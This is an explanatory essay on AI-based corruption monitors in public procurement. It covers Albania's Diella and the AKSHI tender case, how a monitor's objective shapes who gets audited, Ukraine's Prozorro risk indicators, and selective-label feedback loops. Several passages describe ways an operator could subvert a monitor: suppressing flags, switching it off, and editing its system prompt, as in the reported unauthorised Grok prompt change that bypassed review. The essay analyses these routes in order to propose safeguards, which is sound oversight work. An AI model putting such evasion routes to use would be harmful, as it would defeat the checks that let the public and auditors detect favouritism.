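In Albania, most of these powers would have fallen to AKSHI, the National Agency for Information Society. Prosecutors now accuse its two most senior officials of rigging the agency's tenders. AKSHI runs the e-Albania portal, where citizens get public services and documents, and Tirana Times describes the agency as an office under the prime minister's authority. In January 2025 it launched Diella, a chatbot to help people use the portal. GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption* reports that AKSHI built Diella on Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft cloud service that supplies OpenAI's models.

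On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, an AI system, would join his new cabinet with responsibility for public procurement. The law firm Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) quotes his promise of a country where public tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that he also said Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism.

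Parliament approved the cabinet on 18 September. During the session the government played a recorded video in which the avatar, a woman in traditional Albanian dress, said she had no personal ambitions or interests. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*, an EFE news agency report published in El País (Uruguay) a year later, says the new minister had no building, staff or budget of her own. AKSHI went on running the software, and Diella's promotion didn't change who hosted and updated the system or who could turn it off.

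### The case against AKSHI's managers

Three months later SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime, took action against eight people. AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were among them, and both were placed under house arrest. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025), published on 16 December, says prosecutors suspected them of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders. The prime minister's office did not answer the newspaper's questions before publication.

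Prosecutors have examined 19 AKSHI tenders with a combined ceiling of about 5.9 billion lek (€59 million). According to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026), they allege that the group chose winners in advance, inflated prices and steered millions of euros to companies connected to two businessmen. They also allege that it used threats and violence to make competitors drop their complaints. AKSHI had classified some of the contracts as state secrets. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) also reports alleged kickbacks, some of them in cash hidden in wine boxes, citing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project.

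These are still allegations. In January 2026 Koha reported that prosecutors had not yet formally charged the two officials, and quoted Rama as saying that "we have to wait and see." On 24 March a court replaced Delibashi's house arrest with orders to report to the judicial police and not to leave the country, according to Java News' *Lirohet nga arresti shtëpiak ish-zv.drejtoresha e AKSHI-t*. The next day prosecutors questioned Karçanaj, who was still under house arrest, for about two hours. By then both women faced charges of violating equality in tenders and of taking part in a structured criminal group, according to Radio Nacional's *E akuzuar si pjesë e grupit kriminal në AKSHI, Mirlinda Karcanaj del*.

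By May the Supreme Court had also replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a duty to report, according to Java News' *Nuk pres të më besojë njeri. Karçanaj thyen heshtjen*. In the television appearance that the article describes, she defended her twelve years at the agency and asked for a process that did not presume her guilty. She was still reporting to prosecutors in November, when Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* covered one of her visits. The two businessmen stayed out of custody longer, until the authorities arrested one in France in July 2026 and the other in the Albanian port of Durrës on 26 August.

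Press accounts disagree on how far the case has gone. Anliker, writing for a Swiss newspaper, refers to an indictment, but IntelliNews reported in mid-August that prosecutors had charged the accused but not indicted any of them, and that the investigation was continuing. A first-instance court approved seizures worth more than €40 million, but an appeals court later overturned part of what prosecutors had asked for. In September, El País (Uruguay) still put the frozen property, vehicles, accounts and cash at over €40 million. A freeze keeps assets in place while a case runs, but does not establish that anyone stole them.

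None of the allegations concerns Diella itself. IntelliNews reports that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and El País (Uruguay) found no indication that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing. But Diella had not yet begun to check tenders, so the lack of allegations is very weak evidence that it can resist corruption.

The case shows a conflict of interest that would remain even if a court acquitted everybody. AKSHI buys technology worth tens of millions of euros. If Diella were to examine those purchases, the agency would be running the system that monitors it. Its managers could see a flag about their own tender before anyone else, and decide whether the system should still raise it after the next update.

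### Would Diella have caught the alleged scheme?

Andi Hoxhaj, a specialist in Balkan law at King's College London, thought it was too early to assess Diella properly. He told El País that people should judge it by its purpose, which is to detect irregularities among companies that bid for public contracts and determine whether they qualify. That purpose is narrower than "100% free of corruption", and a system that fulfilled it perfectly could still have missed most of what prosecutors describe at AKSHI.

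Prosecutors suspect Karçanaj and Delibashi of favouring certain companies through unlawful criteria, according to Albeu. If a buyer writes the criteria to suit one company, that company will pass a check on whether bidders qualify. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors suspect a group of kidnapping a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatening to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The alleged threats took place outside the tender files, which would show only that a bidder had withdrawn his appeals.

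A better-designed monitor might still have helped. It is unusual for one company to abandon a dozen appeals against the same agency, and a simple rule could flag it. But somebody would have had to think of the rule, and the flag would have had to reach a person outside AKSHI, because if the allegations are true, an e-mail to the agency's own director would have achieved nothing.

### The government's defence

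Rama told critics that the government was giving Diella only the work it does better than people, processing data quickly, and not responsibility for governing or taking final decisions. El País reports that he also argued that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals. He often calls Albania a country of cousins, where everyone knows someone, which may be why he likes the idea of handing procurement work to a system with no personal ties.

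The two halves of this defence conflict. If officials take the final decisions, a machine can't award a contract by mistake and citizens know whom to blame, but the officials can still favour their relatives. Andoni, a commentator quoted in Kosovo Online's *Avatar modeled after an actress becomes part of the Albanian cabinet*, said that officials sign off on procurement decisions in any case. He thought that the way people present documents and enter them into the system would show whether it was open to manipulation.

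The government has also said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, though IntelliNews noted in August 2026 that the government had not yet fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. By November, Rama had announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he says that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand, and that the process "will not be closed off on Diella's screen", contrary to what people had first said.

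Letting losing bidders inspect the file is the best safeguard in the government's plans. They know the market, have money at stake and will look for favouritism without being asked. They could catch a suppressed flag that no statistic would reveal. But the alleged group is said to have frightened these same people into silence, and the right to inspect would do little good if they are afraid to use it. The right would also need to cover contracts that the state classifies as secret, or agencies would have a reason to classify more of them.

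### The project a year on

In September 2026, a year after Diella's appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that its role in public tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, the head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency, told the network that the project was "still in development". El País (Uruguay), relaying the interview, says that the people in charge had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker, and that outsiders did not know whether it had been trained as an independent system.

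As a citizens' assistant, version 4.0 of Diella handled about 20,000 interactions a day, according to government figures in a video message reported in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The message describes the transformation of procurement as a task that the government has entrusted to Diella, but it does not clearly say that the work is under way. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has said that she aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to an undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

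The plans have since grown into a new model in which a central purchasing body will buy for state institutions. AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will manage a virtual file on each business, so that companies no longer have to gather papers for every bid. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* says this will save businesses time and money, and it surely would. It would also give the operator much more power over the records. At present, a company that loses a contract over a missing certificate knows whether it sent one. If the state assembles the file, an official could exclude a bidder by letting a document expire, and the monitor would then correctly report that the bidder didn't qualify. Companies would need to see their own files, with a dated record of every change, before the deadline for bids.

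### Who answers for the decisions

Opposition politicians asked early on whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud, and jokingly suggested the programmer. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, and Akin says people therefore see the appointment as symbolic. Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) explains that the president's decree authorised Rama to create the virtual ministry. That might make Rama responsible for it, but El País (Uruguay) reports that nobody ever named a specific person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. By September 2026, the opposition Democratic Party had taken the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court.

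In her defence, Karçanaj argues in Java News' *SPAK e shikoja me admirim”, Karçanaj për akuzat ndaj saj* that the head of an institution has an administrative duty to keep the work running, but does not become a criminal because someone further down the chain broke the law. This is fair as a general principle, and whether it fits her case is for the courts to decide. Applied to a monitor, though, it could leave nobody to blame, because the director can say that she only kept the system running, the technician can say that he only installed the update, and the minister is software, which can't be held responsible.

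A government could avoid much of this by making a named official responsible for each of the operator's powers. One official would sign for every update, another for every closed flag, and a third for any decision to suspend the system. Signatures don't stop collusion, since a bribed official can still sign, but they give prosecutors somewhere to start and make it harder to shift blame onto an innocent subordinate.

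### Zero Trust and the off switch

Diella's critics worry that its operator might manipulate it. China's Zero Trust system is the usual example of the opposite problem, because officials supposedly turned it off for working too well. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that the system had flagged thousands of officials for suspicious behaviour by comparing government databases, and that some local governments had since stopped using it.

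The original report has better evidence for the shutdowns than for the motive behind them. It relied on researchers involved in the project, who thought that officials were uncomfortable with the technology, and its headline phrased the claim that the system was too efficient as a question. The researchers also conceded that the system was poor at explaining its suspicions, which is a good reason to stop using a tool that can end careers. Later accounts largely repeat the same article, so they add little confirmation. The story is plausible and fits what the theory of guards would predict about officials who control the system that inspects them, but the evidence doesn't establish that they shut it down to protect corruption.

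The shutdown alone doesn't show whether officials feared the monitor or had a good reason to stop using it. If the local governments had published error rates and those were high, a good reason would be more likely. If they had closed the system while serious flags were waiting, and nobody had then investigated those flags by other means, fear would be more likely. An operator that keeps the unfinished cases and hands them over at a shutdown can therefore show that it acted properly, while deleting them leads people to assume the worst.

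Building a monitor that nobody can switch off would be unwise. Most of Alice's alerts on three state technology companies in 2021 were unfounded, and an operator has to be able to stop a system that produces false accusations. A more sensible rule would let the operator suspend the monitor immediately for up to a few days, with a published reason, and require another body's consent for anything longer. Tenders that arrived during a suspension would stay in the queue, so the operator could delay the check on a favoured supplier but not cancel it.

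Such a rule applies only when someone openly switches the monitor off. A corrupt operator who can suppress flags one at a time has little reason to do that, because it would attract attention. To make both shutdowns and suppressed flags harder to hide, the operator could publish a weekly count of tenders received, flags raised and flags closed, broken down by agency. The counts would not help a bidder evade the tests, and a journalist could see within days that the flags on one agency had stopped.

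## Who decides what the monitor looks for

An operator can protect a friend without suppressing any flags by setting up the monitor so that it never checks for what the friend does. A weekly count of flags would look normal because none would have been removed. This kind of favouritism is also hard to prove, because even an honest operator has to leave some things out of the monitor's checks.

### From an aim to a list of cases

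Somebody has to replace "corruption" with a quantity that a computer can calculate, such as the chance that an audit would uncover a serious breach of the rules, or the amount of money the state would lose. Somebody also has to set a threshold above which a case counts as suspicious, and a budget that limits how many cases investigators open.

Suppose an audit office is looking at four contracts and has enough staff to investigate two of them. The figures here are only an illustration:

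| Contract | Chance of wrongdoing | Loss if there is any | Expected loss | Cost to investigate | Expected loss per euro of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School meals | 60% | €5,000 | €3,000 | €200 | €15 |
| Office repairs | 50% | €10,000 | €5,000 | €500 | €10 |
| Hospital scanners | 10% | €400,000 | €40,000 | €20,000 | €2 |
| Motorway | 4% | €5 million | €200,000 | €125,000 | €1.60 |

If the office ranks the contracts by the chance of wrongdoing, it investigates the school meals and the office repairs. It has an 80% chance of catching somebody but uncovers only €8,000 on average. If it ranks them by expected loss (the chance multiplied by the amount), it investigates the motorway and the hospital scanners. It then uncovers €240,000 on average but has an 86% chance of finding nothing. An office that has to show parliament a long list of culprits will prefer the first ranking, and a finance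 minister who is short of money will prefer the second. If the office ranks by expected loss per euro spent on investigation, it chooses the school meals and the repairs again, because a clerk can check those invoices in an afternoon while the motorway needs engineers.

Every ranking uses the same predictions, so testing the model's accuracy can't show which ranking to use. The choice depends on whether the state should worry more about frequent small thefts or rare large ones. This is a political decision, though a programmer may end up making it.

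Setting a threshold also takes judgement, because the right number can't be derived from a definition of corruption. In late 2025 the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch worked with Prozorro, the country's electronic procurement system, to add two indicators for suspicious changes to signed contracts. One flags any contract with three or more amendments. The other flags contracts in which the parties justified at least two amendments as improving the quality of what the state was buying. In two weeks the indicators produced 4,195 flags, on contracts worth an estimated €790 million. Some of those contracts had as many as 11 amendments, so a threshold of ten would still have caught the most extreme cases and spared auditors a great many others.

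StateWatch also examined 26 contracts of the state body that buys food and fuel for the army, and every one had at least two amendments labelled as quality improvements. Most of these amendments changed bank details, tax codes or other administrative and financial terms. This misuse of the quality-improvement clause is worth asking about, but it may just be bad paperwork. With thousands of flags a fortnight, somebody has to choose which contracts to ask about.

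### What the American tax authority looked for

The best evidence that a monitor's objective determines who gets watched comes from US tax audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied about 148 million individual returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits of them by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency.

The IRS does not collect data on race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They calculated the difference in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. The first weights each return by that probability, and the second fits a straight line relating audit rates to it. Under certain conditions, the first method understates the true gap and the second overstates it. The researchers checked those conditions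 by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, where people report their own race, and the conditions held for the population as a whole.

On these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it did not use race to select them. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment through the tax system to low- and middle-income working households. Black claimants were more likely to face an audit than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

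To find out why, the researchers needed to know what audits would have found on returns that the IRS had never selected. They used nearly 72,000 returns that the agency had audited at random, almost line by line, to measure how much tax people underreport. From the EITC claims among these, they simulated what would happen if the IRS audited the same share of claimants as before, about 1.45%, but chose them differently:

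| How the IRS chooses EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest predicted underreported tax of every kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Targeting overclaimed credits nearly reproduces the real gap, while targeting all underreported tax reverses it. The claimants who underreported most were often people with substantial business income who hid enough of it to seem poor enough for the credit, and few of them were Black. Black claimants were more likely to have claimed a child the rules did not let them claim. The researchers suggest this is partly because an unmarried person can't claim a partner's child, even if they help support the child.

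The IRS was not selecting the returns with the most underreported tax. In the simulation, returns chosen for predicted total underreporting had an average of $10,164 in underreported tax, compared with $5,952 for those chosen for overclaimed credits. But auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the agency about $370, compared with about $23 for other EITC returns. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost, though in the short term the agency would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

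Income shows a similar pattern. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), by Black, Elzayn and others, compares IRS models that predict whether a taxpayer has misreported with models that predict the amount. More flexible models for predicting whether someone had misreported were more accurate but concentrated audits even more on lower- and middle-income taxpayers. Predicting the amount made audits rise roughly with income and brought in significantly more revenue. When the researchers instead chose audits for the best return on their cost, nearly all fell on lower-income taxpayers, much as school meals returned to the top of the table above.

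The tax study is limited because the researchers inferred race and tested the alternative policies only in simulation. The objective also doesn't explain the whole gap. When the simulation assumed perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed credits, the gap was 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.96 in reality. Uneven prediction errors, a problem with the data rather than the objective, may account for some of the rest. But the reversal is large, and it appeared whether the researchers used predictions or the true amounts.

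These were individual taxpayers, many of them poor, and the study does not show that a procurement monitor would treat firms differently by race. The study is still relevant because different groups tend to break different rules, so a monitor designed to find one kind of offence will concentrate on whoever commits it. A small town with one overworked clerk probably files more defective paperwork than a construction company with a legal department, which can produce a perfect file for an inflated contract. If the operator counts breaches, auditors will spend their time in small towns. A minister with friends in construction could choose that objective and defend it as neutral because no rule would name those friends.

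### One sentence in a system prompt

The operator of a language model can set its objective in a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any case. For example, the operator might write, "Flag any specification that only one supplier could meet." If the operator adds "unless the buyer gives a technical reason", a buyer who writes a plausible paragraph about compatibility may avoid a flag. Anyone with permission to edit the prompt can make this change in a minute, without retraining the model or touching the data. Changing a number in a fixed rule is just as quick, but its effect is much easier to predict.

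xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had this problem with Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. In May 2025 Grok began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. According to a company statement that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced, somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said broke its internal policies.

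xAI did have a process for reviewing changes, but whoever edited the prompt got round it, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. After the May incident it promised further checks, a team to watch for problems around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone could comment on each change.

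This is the company's own explanation of an embarrassing failure, so it deserves some caution. Either one person could override the company's controls, or management approved the change and blamed somebody else, and both would be bad in a company running a monitor. It can also be hard to tell what a change has done. When Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, xAI did not clarify whether the May edit was responsible, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

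People noticed the change to Grok because the chatbot brought up South Africa in public. If someone edited a procurement monitor's prompt to accept one supplier's explanations, the only visible result would be fewer flags on that supplier. Staff should not be able to bypass review, so the system should refuse to load any prompt that a second person has not approved. A changed prompt also needs the same side-by-side test as any other update. Publishing the prompt would help too, but outsiders would still need proof that it is the one in use.

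### Secret criteria and published ones

The IRS keeps the details of its audit selection confidential. It shared information about the process with members of Elzayn's team, but reasonably barred them from disclosing anything that would help taxpayers manipulate their chance of an audit.

But secrecy also makes it harder for voters to see a policy choice they might dispute. The government had said publicly that selection ignored race and place of residence, which was reassuring but did not reveal the outcome. Outsiders would have learned more from a statement of what the system predicts, how many audits each programme carries out, and how those audits fall on different groups. The agency could publish all of this without publishing the warning signs themselves. Publishing the objective would, however, tell people who hide business income that the IRS was mostly looking elsewhere. Still, it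 would be odd to let a government keep a bad priority secret because some people might exploit it.

Ukraine has gone much further towards openness. In August 2017 a public risk-indicator system for Prozorro went online with 16 indicators. Transparency International Ukraine's *The new electronic monitoring tool for ProZorro is launched* (2017) names some of them, including unusually large savings and suppliers that work with only one customer. The results appeared in real time on the website of Dozorro, a project in which the organisation and other campaigners check public purchases and report violations. An official named Nefyodov said an electronic system could not be biased against anyone, according to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center. The developers also encouraged buyers to check their own tenders for mistakes with the indicators.

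State auditors have a separate set of indicators, and people can influence what these flag by choosing the settings before the software runs. *Digital tools to monitor and predict risks*, an entry on the website of the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory (OPSI), says that a ministry sets the rules of the procurement system and that every risk parameter is adjustable. The tool flagged 15% of transactions as risky each week, according to the entry, and that share depends on the settings chosen. The entry still calls the indicators "incorruptible" because there is "no room for human interference".

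The finance ministry publishes the official indicators in an order, which has let outsiders find faults in them. *How to Improve Procurement Monitoring* (Kuts, 2023), a report for Transparency International Ukraine, found that the indicators in the 2020 order no longer matched the procurement rules that the government introduced in October 2022 for the period of martial law, so the monitor was checking tenders against the wrong rules. Nobody outside the government could have shown this if the indicators had been secret. In September 2024 the ministry approved a new version, *Методика визначення автоматичних індикаторів ризиків* (Ministry of Finance of Ukraine, 2024), which defines indicators as criteria with parameters set in advance.

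Publishing the criteria also makes it easier to catch an operator who suppresses flags. If the procurement data are public too, a journalist can rerun the test and list the tenders that should have been flagged. It is hard to say how often dishonest buyers in Ukraine use the published criteria to avoid a flag, because those who succeed don't appear in the flag data.

Even so, published indicators only partly determine who gets watched. Kuts explains that an indicator is one of several legal grounds for a review, along with media reports, information from officials or civil society groups, and signs the auditors find themselves. Complaints from bidders are not among them. The head of the audit body, a deputy or another authorised person decides whether to open a review, and the law sets no method for deciding which tenders come first. The public can see each review the auditors open, but not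 the preliminary work that led them to choose it. A corrupt official could therefore give a friend's tender the lowest priority without changing the indicators.

Dozorro's team initially used 40 published risk indicators, according to another OECD OPSI entry. In November 2018 the project presented software that learns to identify tenders with a high risk of corruption. Transparency International Ukraine's *DOZORRO artificial intelligence to find violations in ProZorro* (2018) describes it as vastly different from the state auditors' indicators. A system that learns from examples has no short list for a dishonest buyer to study, and its designers can retrain it when buyers change their habits. But it is also harder for the public to challenge, because what it looks for now depends on the people who decide which past tenders count as suspicious, and their judgements are harder to read than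 a ministerial order.

A sensible compromise would tell the public the monitor's objective, the general types of wrongdoing it covers, the size of the investigation budget, and the results for different kinds of buyer and supplier. An auditor outside the operator's control would see the exact criteria and every change to them. The public would still have to rely on the auditor, but not on the operator alone.

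### Rules set by parliament or by citizens

If choosing an objective is political, there is a good case for not leaving it to the operator. A ministerial order, as in Ukraine, at least puts the rules on record, but the ministry that writes it also buys goods and services. A law could require the monitor to cover every ministry, reserve some investigations for large contracts, and forbid the operator from changing the objective without parliament's consent.

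Elected politicians can set bad priorities too. Elzayn and colleagues trace the high audit rate for EITC claimants to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted tougher enforcement against claimants and House Republicans agreed to preserve funding for the credit. But Congress did not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other underreported tax, so the agency had considerable freedom to decide what to look for.

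A law also can't cover every software update, and US federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that each agency keep a dossier on the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of any AI system it uses in an official decision. If an update effectively amended the rule the system applied, the agency would have to follow a formal process, as it does for other rule changes. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards.

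For a monitor, this would mean that correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt needed no procedure, while adding an exception for technical reasons did. Many changes fall in between. A new version of the underlying model may follow the same words differently, and the operator will usually be the first to decide whether the difference matters. Audits are also limited here, because a system can pass every accuracy test even if it has been given the wrong aim. An IRS model that predicted overclaimed credits perfectly would still miss much of the hidden business income.

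Formal process can also be slow. Caputo describes a revision of an American air-quality standard that took three years and 700,000 public comments to change one number. A procurement monitor that needed three years to add an indicator could not catch a new kind of fraud in time. It would make more sense to require debate for changes in priorities and let the operator add urgent tests immediately, provided that the tests expire unless someone outside the agency approves them.

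Citizens could help set the priorities. A panel drawn by lot could look at something like the table of four contracts, hear from auditors and suppliers, and say how to divide effort between small and large thefts. Its members would not need to understand machine learning, and suppliers would find it hard to bribe them before they were drawn. But whoever prepared the examples could influence the answer, for instance by leaving out the motorway. And if the panel asked the operator to prioritise "serious harm to public services", an official would still have to decide whether €400,000 missing from a hospital was more serious than €5 million missing from a road.

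Judges also interpret the rules when somebody challenges a monitor's operator. Kuts describes a 2023 case in which a Ukrainian court found no evidence that a regional audit office had permission to review a tender outside its territory. The court held that this was enough to cancel the office's findings, whatever the merits of the tender. Legal limits can restrain an operator who picks his own targets, but a guilty buyer can also use them to get findings cancelled. Courts also act only when somebody brings a case, and it is hard to sue over a flag that the rules never produced.

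## Who controls the data the monitor learns from

Dozorro's software learns from past tenders that people judged suspicious, and many other corruption models learn from investigations, sanctions or convictions. The people who produced those examples, and the auditors who chose not to open a case, therefore help decide what the monitor flags, even if they never touch the software.

### Cases that nobody investigated

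A bank finds out whether a customer repays a loan only if it grants the loan. Similarly, an audit office usually finds out whether a contract was corrupt only if it investigates. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded answer for a past case, such as "corrupt" or "clean". *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists lending, policing and financial auditing among the fields where the problem occurs. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a closely related problem that doctors have long known as verification bias, which arises because they give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill.

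*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the problem in two formulas. An audit office wants to know P(Y=1|X), the chance that a contract with recorded features X is corrupt. Its data give only P(Y=1|X, D=1), the same chance among contracts that someone decided to investigate (D=1). The two can differ a lot because investigators often act on information that is not in any database, such as an official's family tie to the owner of the winning company.

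Suppose the transport and health ministries each sign 1,000 contracts a year, of which 100 are corrupt. Auditors investigate a random sample of 250 contracts from transport but only 50 from health. They always discover the truth, so they find 25 corrupt transport contracts and 5 corrupt health contracts. A model that counts every other contract as clean will learn a risk of 2.5% for transport and 0.5% for health, when the true figure for both is 10%.

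Leaving out the uninvestigated contracts would give the right answer here only because the auditors chose which ones to investigate at random. If they investigated health contracts only after a tip-off, and 20 of the 50 turned out to be corrupt, the model would learn a risk of 40%. If a friend of the health minister picked 50 contracts that he knew to be clean, it would learn a risk of zero.

### How acting on the scores widens the gap

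Now suppose the office trusts the model that counts uninvestigated contracts as clean. Each year it moves up to 20 investigations from the ministry with the lower score to the one with the higher score, and then retrains the model on that year's results. Both ministries remain equally corrupt throughout:

| Year | Investigations (transport / health) | Corrupt contracts found (transport / health) | Risk the model learns (transport / health) |
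|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 / 50 | 25 / 5 | 2.5% / 0.5% |
| 2 | 270 / 30 | 27 / 3 | 2.7% / 0.3% |
| 3 | 290 / 10 | 29 / 1 | 2.9% / 0.1% |
| 4 | 300 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 3.0% / 0% |

By the fourth year the health ministry has a perfect record and nobody checks its contracts. The office has found 30 corrupt contracts every year, so its annual reports show no sign of a problem. A more cautious office might divide its investigations in proportion to the scores, which would stop the gap from growing but preserve the original five-to-one split indefinitely.

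Investigations may also change behaviour. Avis, Ferraz and Finan found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* that a past audit reduced later corruption in Brazilian municipalities by 8%. If the transport ministry responded similarly, its rate would fall from 10% to 9.2%. Its 250 investigations would still find 23 corrupt contracts against the health ministry's 5, so it would look more than four times as corrupt despite having the lower rate.

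Police forces had this problem earlier. Software that predicts crime from past records sends officers to certain neighbourhoods, where they record more crime, and those records shape the next predictions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) proves in a mathematical model that police can keep returning to the same places regardless of the true crime rates. Reports from the public weaken the loop but do not remove it. Complaints from losing bidders would probably have a similar effect on a procurement monitor.

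Ensign and colleagues show that changing the data fed into the system can stop the loop without altering the software. In the two-ministry example, the office could divide the number of cases found in each ministry by the number of investigations there, which gives 10% for both. But this works only while somebody still investigates some health contracts at random, and in the fourth year there are no health investigations to divide by.

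### Learning from the guilty alone

Real corruption data almost never includes proof that a case was clean. Medina-Hernández, Kertész and Fazekas (2025) dealt with this problem in *Learning from sanctioned government suppliers*, a study of 2.3 million Mexican public contracts from 2011 to 2022. They took their labels from two official lists, one of companies that had issued invoices for simulated transactions and one of companies the government had punished for corruption in public contracting. Of the 14,535 companies listed, 1,673 had contracts in the data. They labelled all of those companies' contracts as fraudulent, regardless of when they were signed, and left the rest unlabelled. This approach, called positive-unlabelled learning, assumes that the unlabelled contracts include both honest and fraudulent ones.

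The best model built by Medina-Hernández and colleagues was on average 2.3 times better than random guessing at identifying contracts of sanctioned companies. This is useful, but the test cases came from the same lists as the training cases, so a model that had learned only which companies officials prefer to punish would also do well. The researchers warn that the authorities that impose sanctions may themselves be corrupt or under political control. They think political bias is fairly limited in their data, which span two governments, because a new government could investigate its predecessor. That helps only after a change of government, so a monitor trained in the middle of a term might have very few sanctions against the current government's friends to learn from.

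A Greek study, *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), helps show when missing labels do the most harm. It models firms in a part of the energy market prone to tax evasion, and includes a rate η at which fraud goes undetected, either because nobody audited the firm or because the audit missed it. If a firm's true risk is p, the labels show only (1 − η)p. In the example above, η is 0.75 for transport contracts and 0.95 for health contracts, so a true risk of 10% appears as 2.5% in transport and 0.5% in health.

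Bourazas and colleagues prove that if η is the same for every firm, all the scores shrink by the same proportion and the ranking stays correct. A tax office that misses most fraud can therefore still train a monitor that ranks firms well, as long as it misses fraud at the same rate for every firm. If the office protects one group of firms, the monitor will rank them too low, even if the office misses far less fraud overall. These methods usually assume that the known offenders are a random sample of all offenders, which is false when some are protected. Medina-Hernández and colleagues say the assumption rarely holds and is a problem in their own data.

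The Greek model has passed a small practical test. The tax authority had already reinspected two of the six highest-ranked firms, independently of the model, and found both noncompliant. It selected the other four for inspection after seeing the results. Two firms are too few to judge the model's accuracy well, and the test doesn't show how many guilty firms the model ranked low.

Many models predict what officials do about corruption rather than corruption itself. Gallego, Rivero and Martínez (2018) acknowledge this. They trained models on more than 2 million Colombian public contracts to predict which would face corruption investigations or implementation problems. The software company Oracle describes a joint study with Brazil's CGU that uses data on sanctioned companies to look for similar behaviour in others. Such a system may find new offenders, but they will probably resemble the ones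 officials already punish.

Political data make the risk worse. *Using Political Party Affiliation Data to Measure Civil Servants' Risk of Corruption* (Carvalho, Ladeira and colleagues, 2014) describes a model, developed with CGU's involvement, that estimates a civil servant's risk from party membership. A statistical test had found the two to be related. If a governing party shielded its members from disciplinary cases, a model like this would learn to associate membership with lower risk.

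### Who can change the records

The agency that buys something usually also enters the contract in the database. It can describe the purchase so vaguely that nobody can compare the price, or leave fields empty. Having only one bidder is a classic warning sign, but in the Mexican data the field that records this was missing for more than 85% of contracts. Carelessness or bad software could explain the gap, but a dishonest buyer would still benefit from it. Buyers can also choose misleading labels, as in Ukraine, where contract amendments labelled as quality improvements mostly changed bank details and similar information.

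A prosecutor can change the data by dropping cases. If he dropped 20 of the 25 transport cases from the first year of the example, and the model counted them as clean, the ministry's score would fall from 2.5% to 0.5%. He might have a good reason each time, such as weak evidence or a lack of staff. Using charges as labels instead of convictions would make dropped cases count, but it would also let a prosecutor damage a rival by charging him and then letting the case lapse. But a monitor that learned only from convictions would treat all 19 tenders under investigation at AKSHI, Albania's state IT agency, as clean until a court convicted somebody.

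Companies supply many of the records about themselves, including their accounts and tax returns. Bourazas and colleagues note that a firm controls the figures it reports but not the firms it trades with. If a wholesaler reports selling €1 million of fuel to a petrol station that reports buying €200,000 worth, at least one figure is wrong. This check fails if the same family owns both businesses and makes the figures match. Officials also file reports about themselves, and the OECD notes that registers of asset declarations often have missing or wrong entries. It warns that a model trained on such data can repeat or worsen existing biases.

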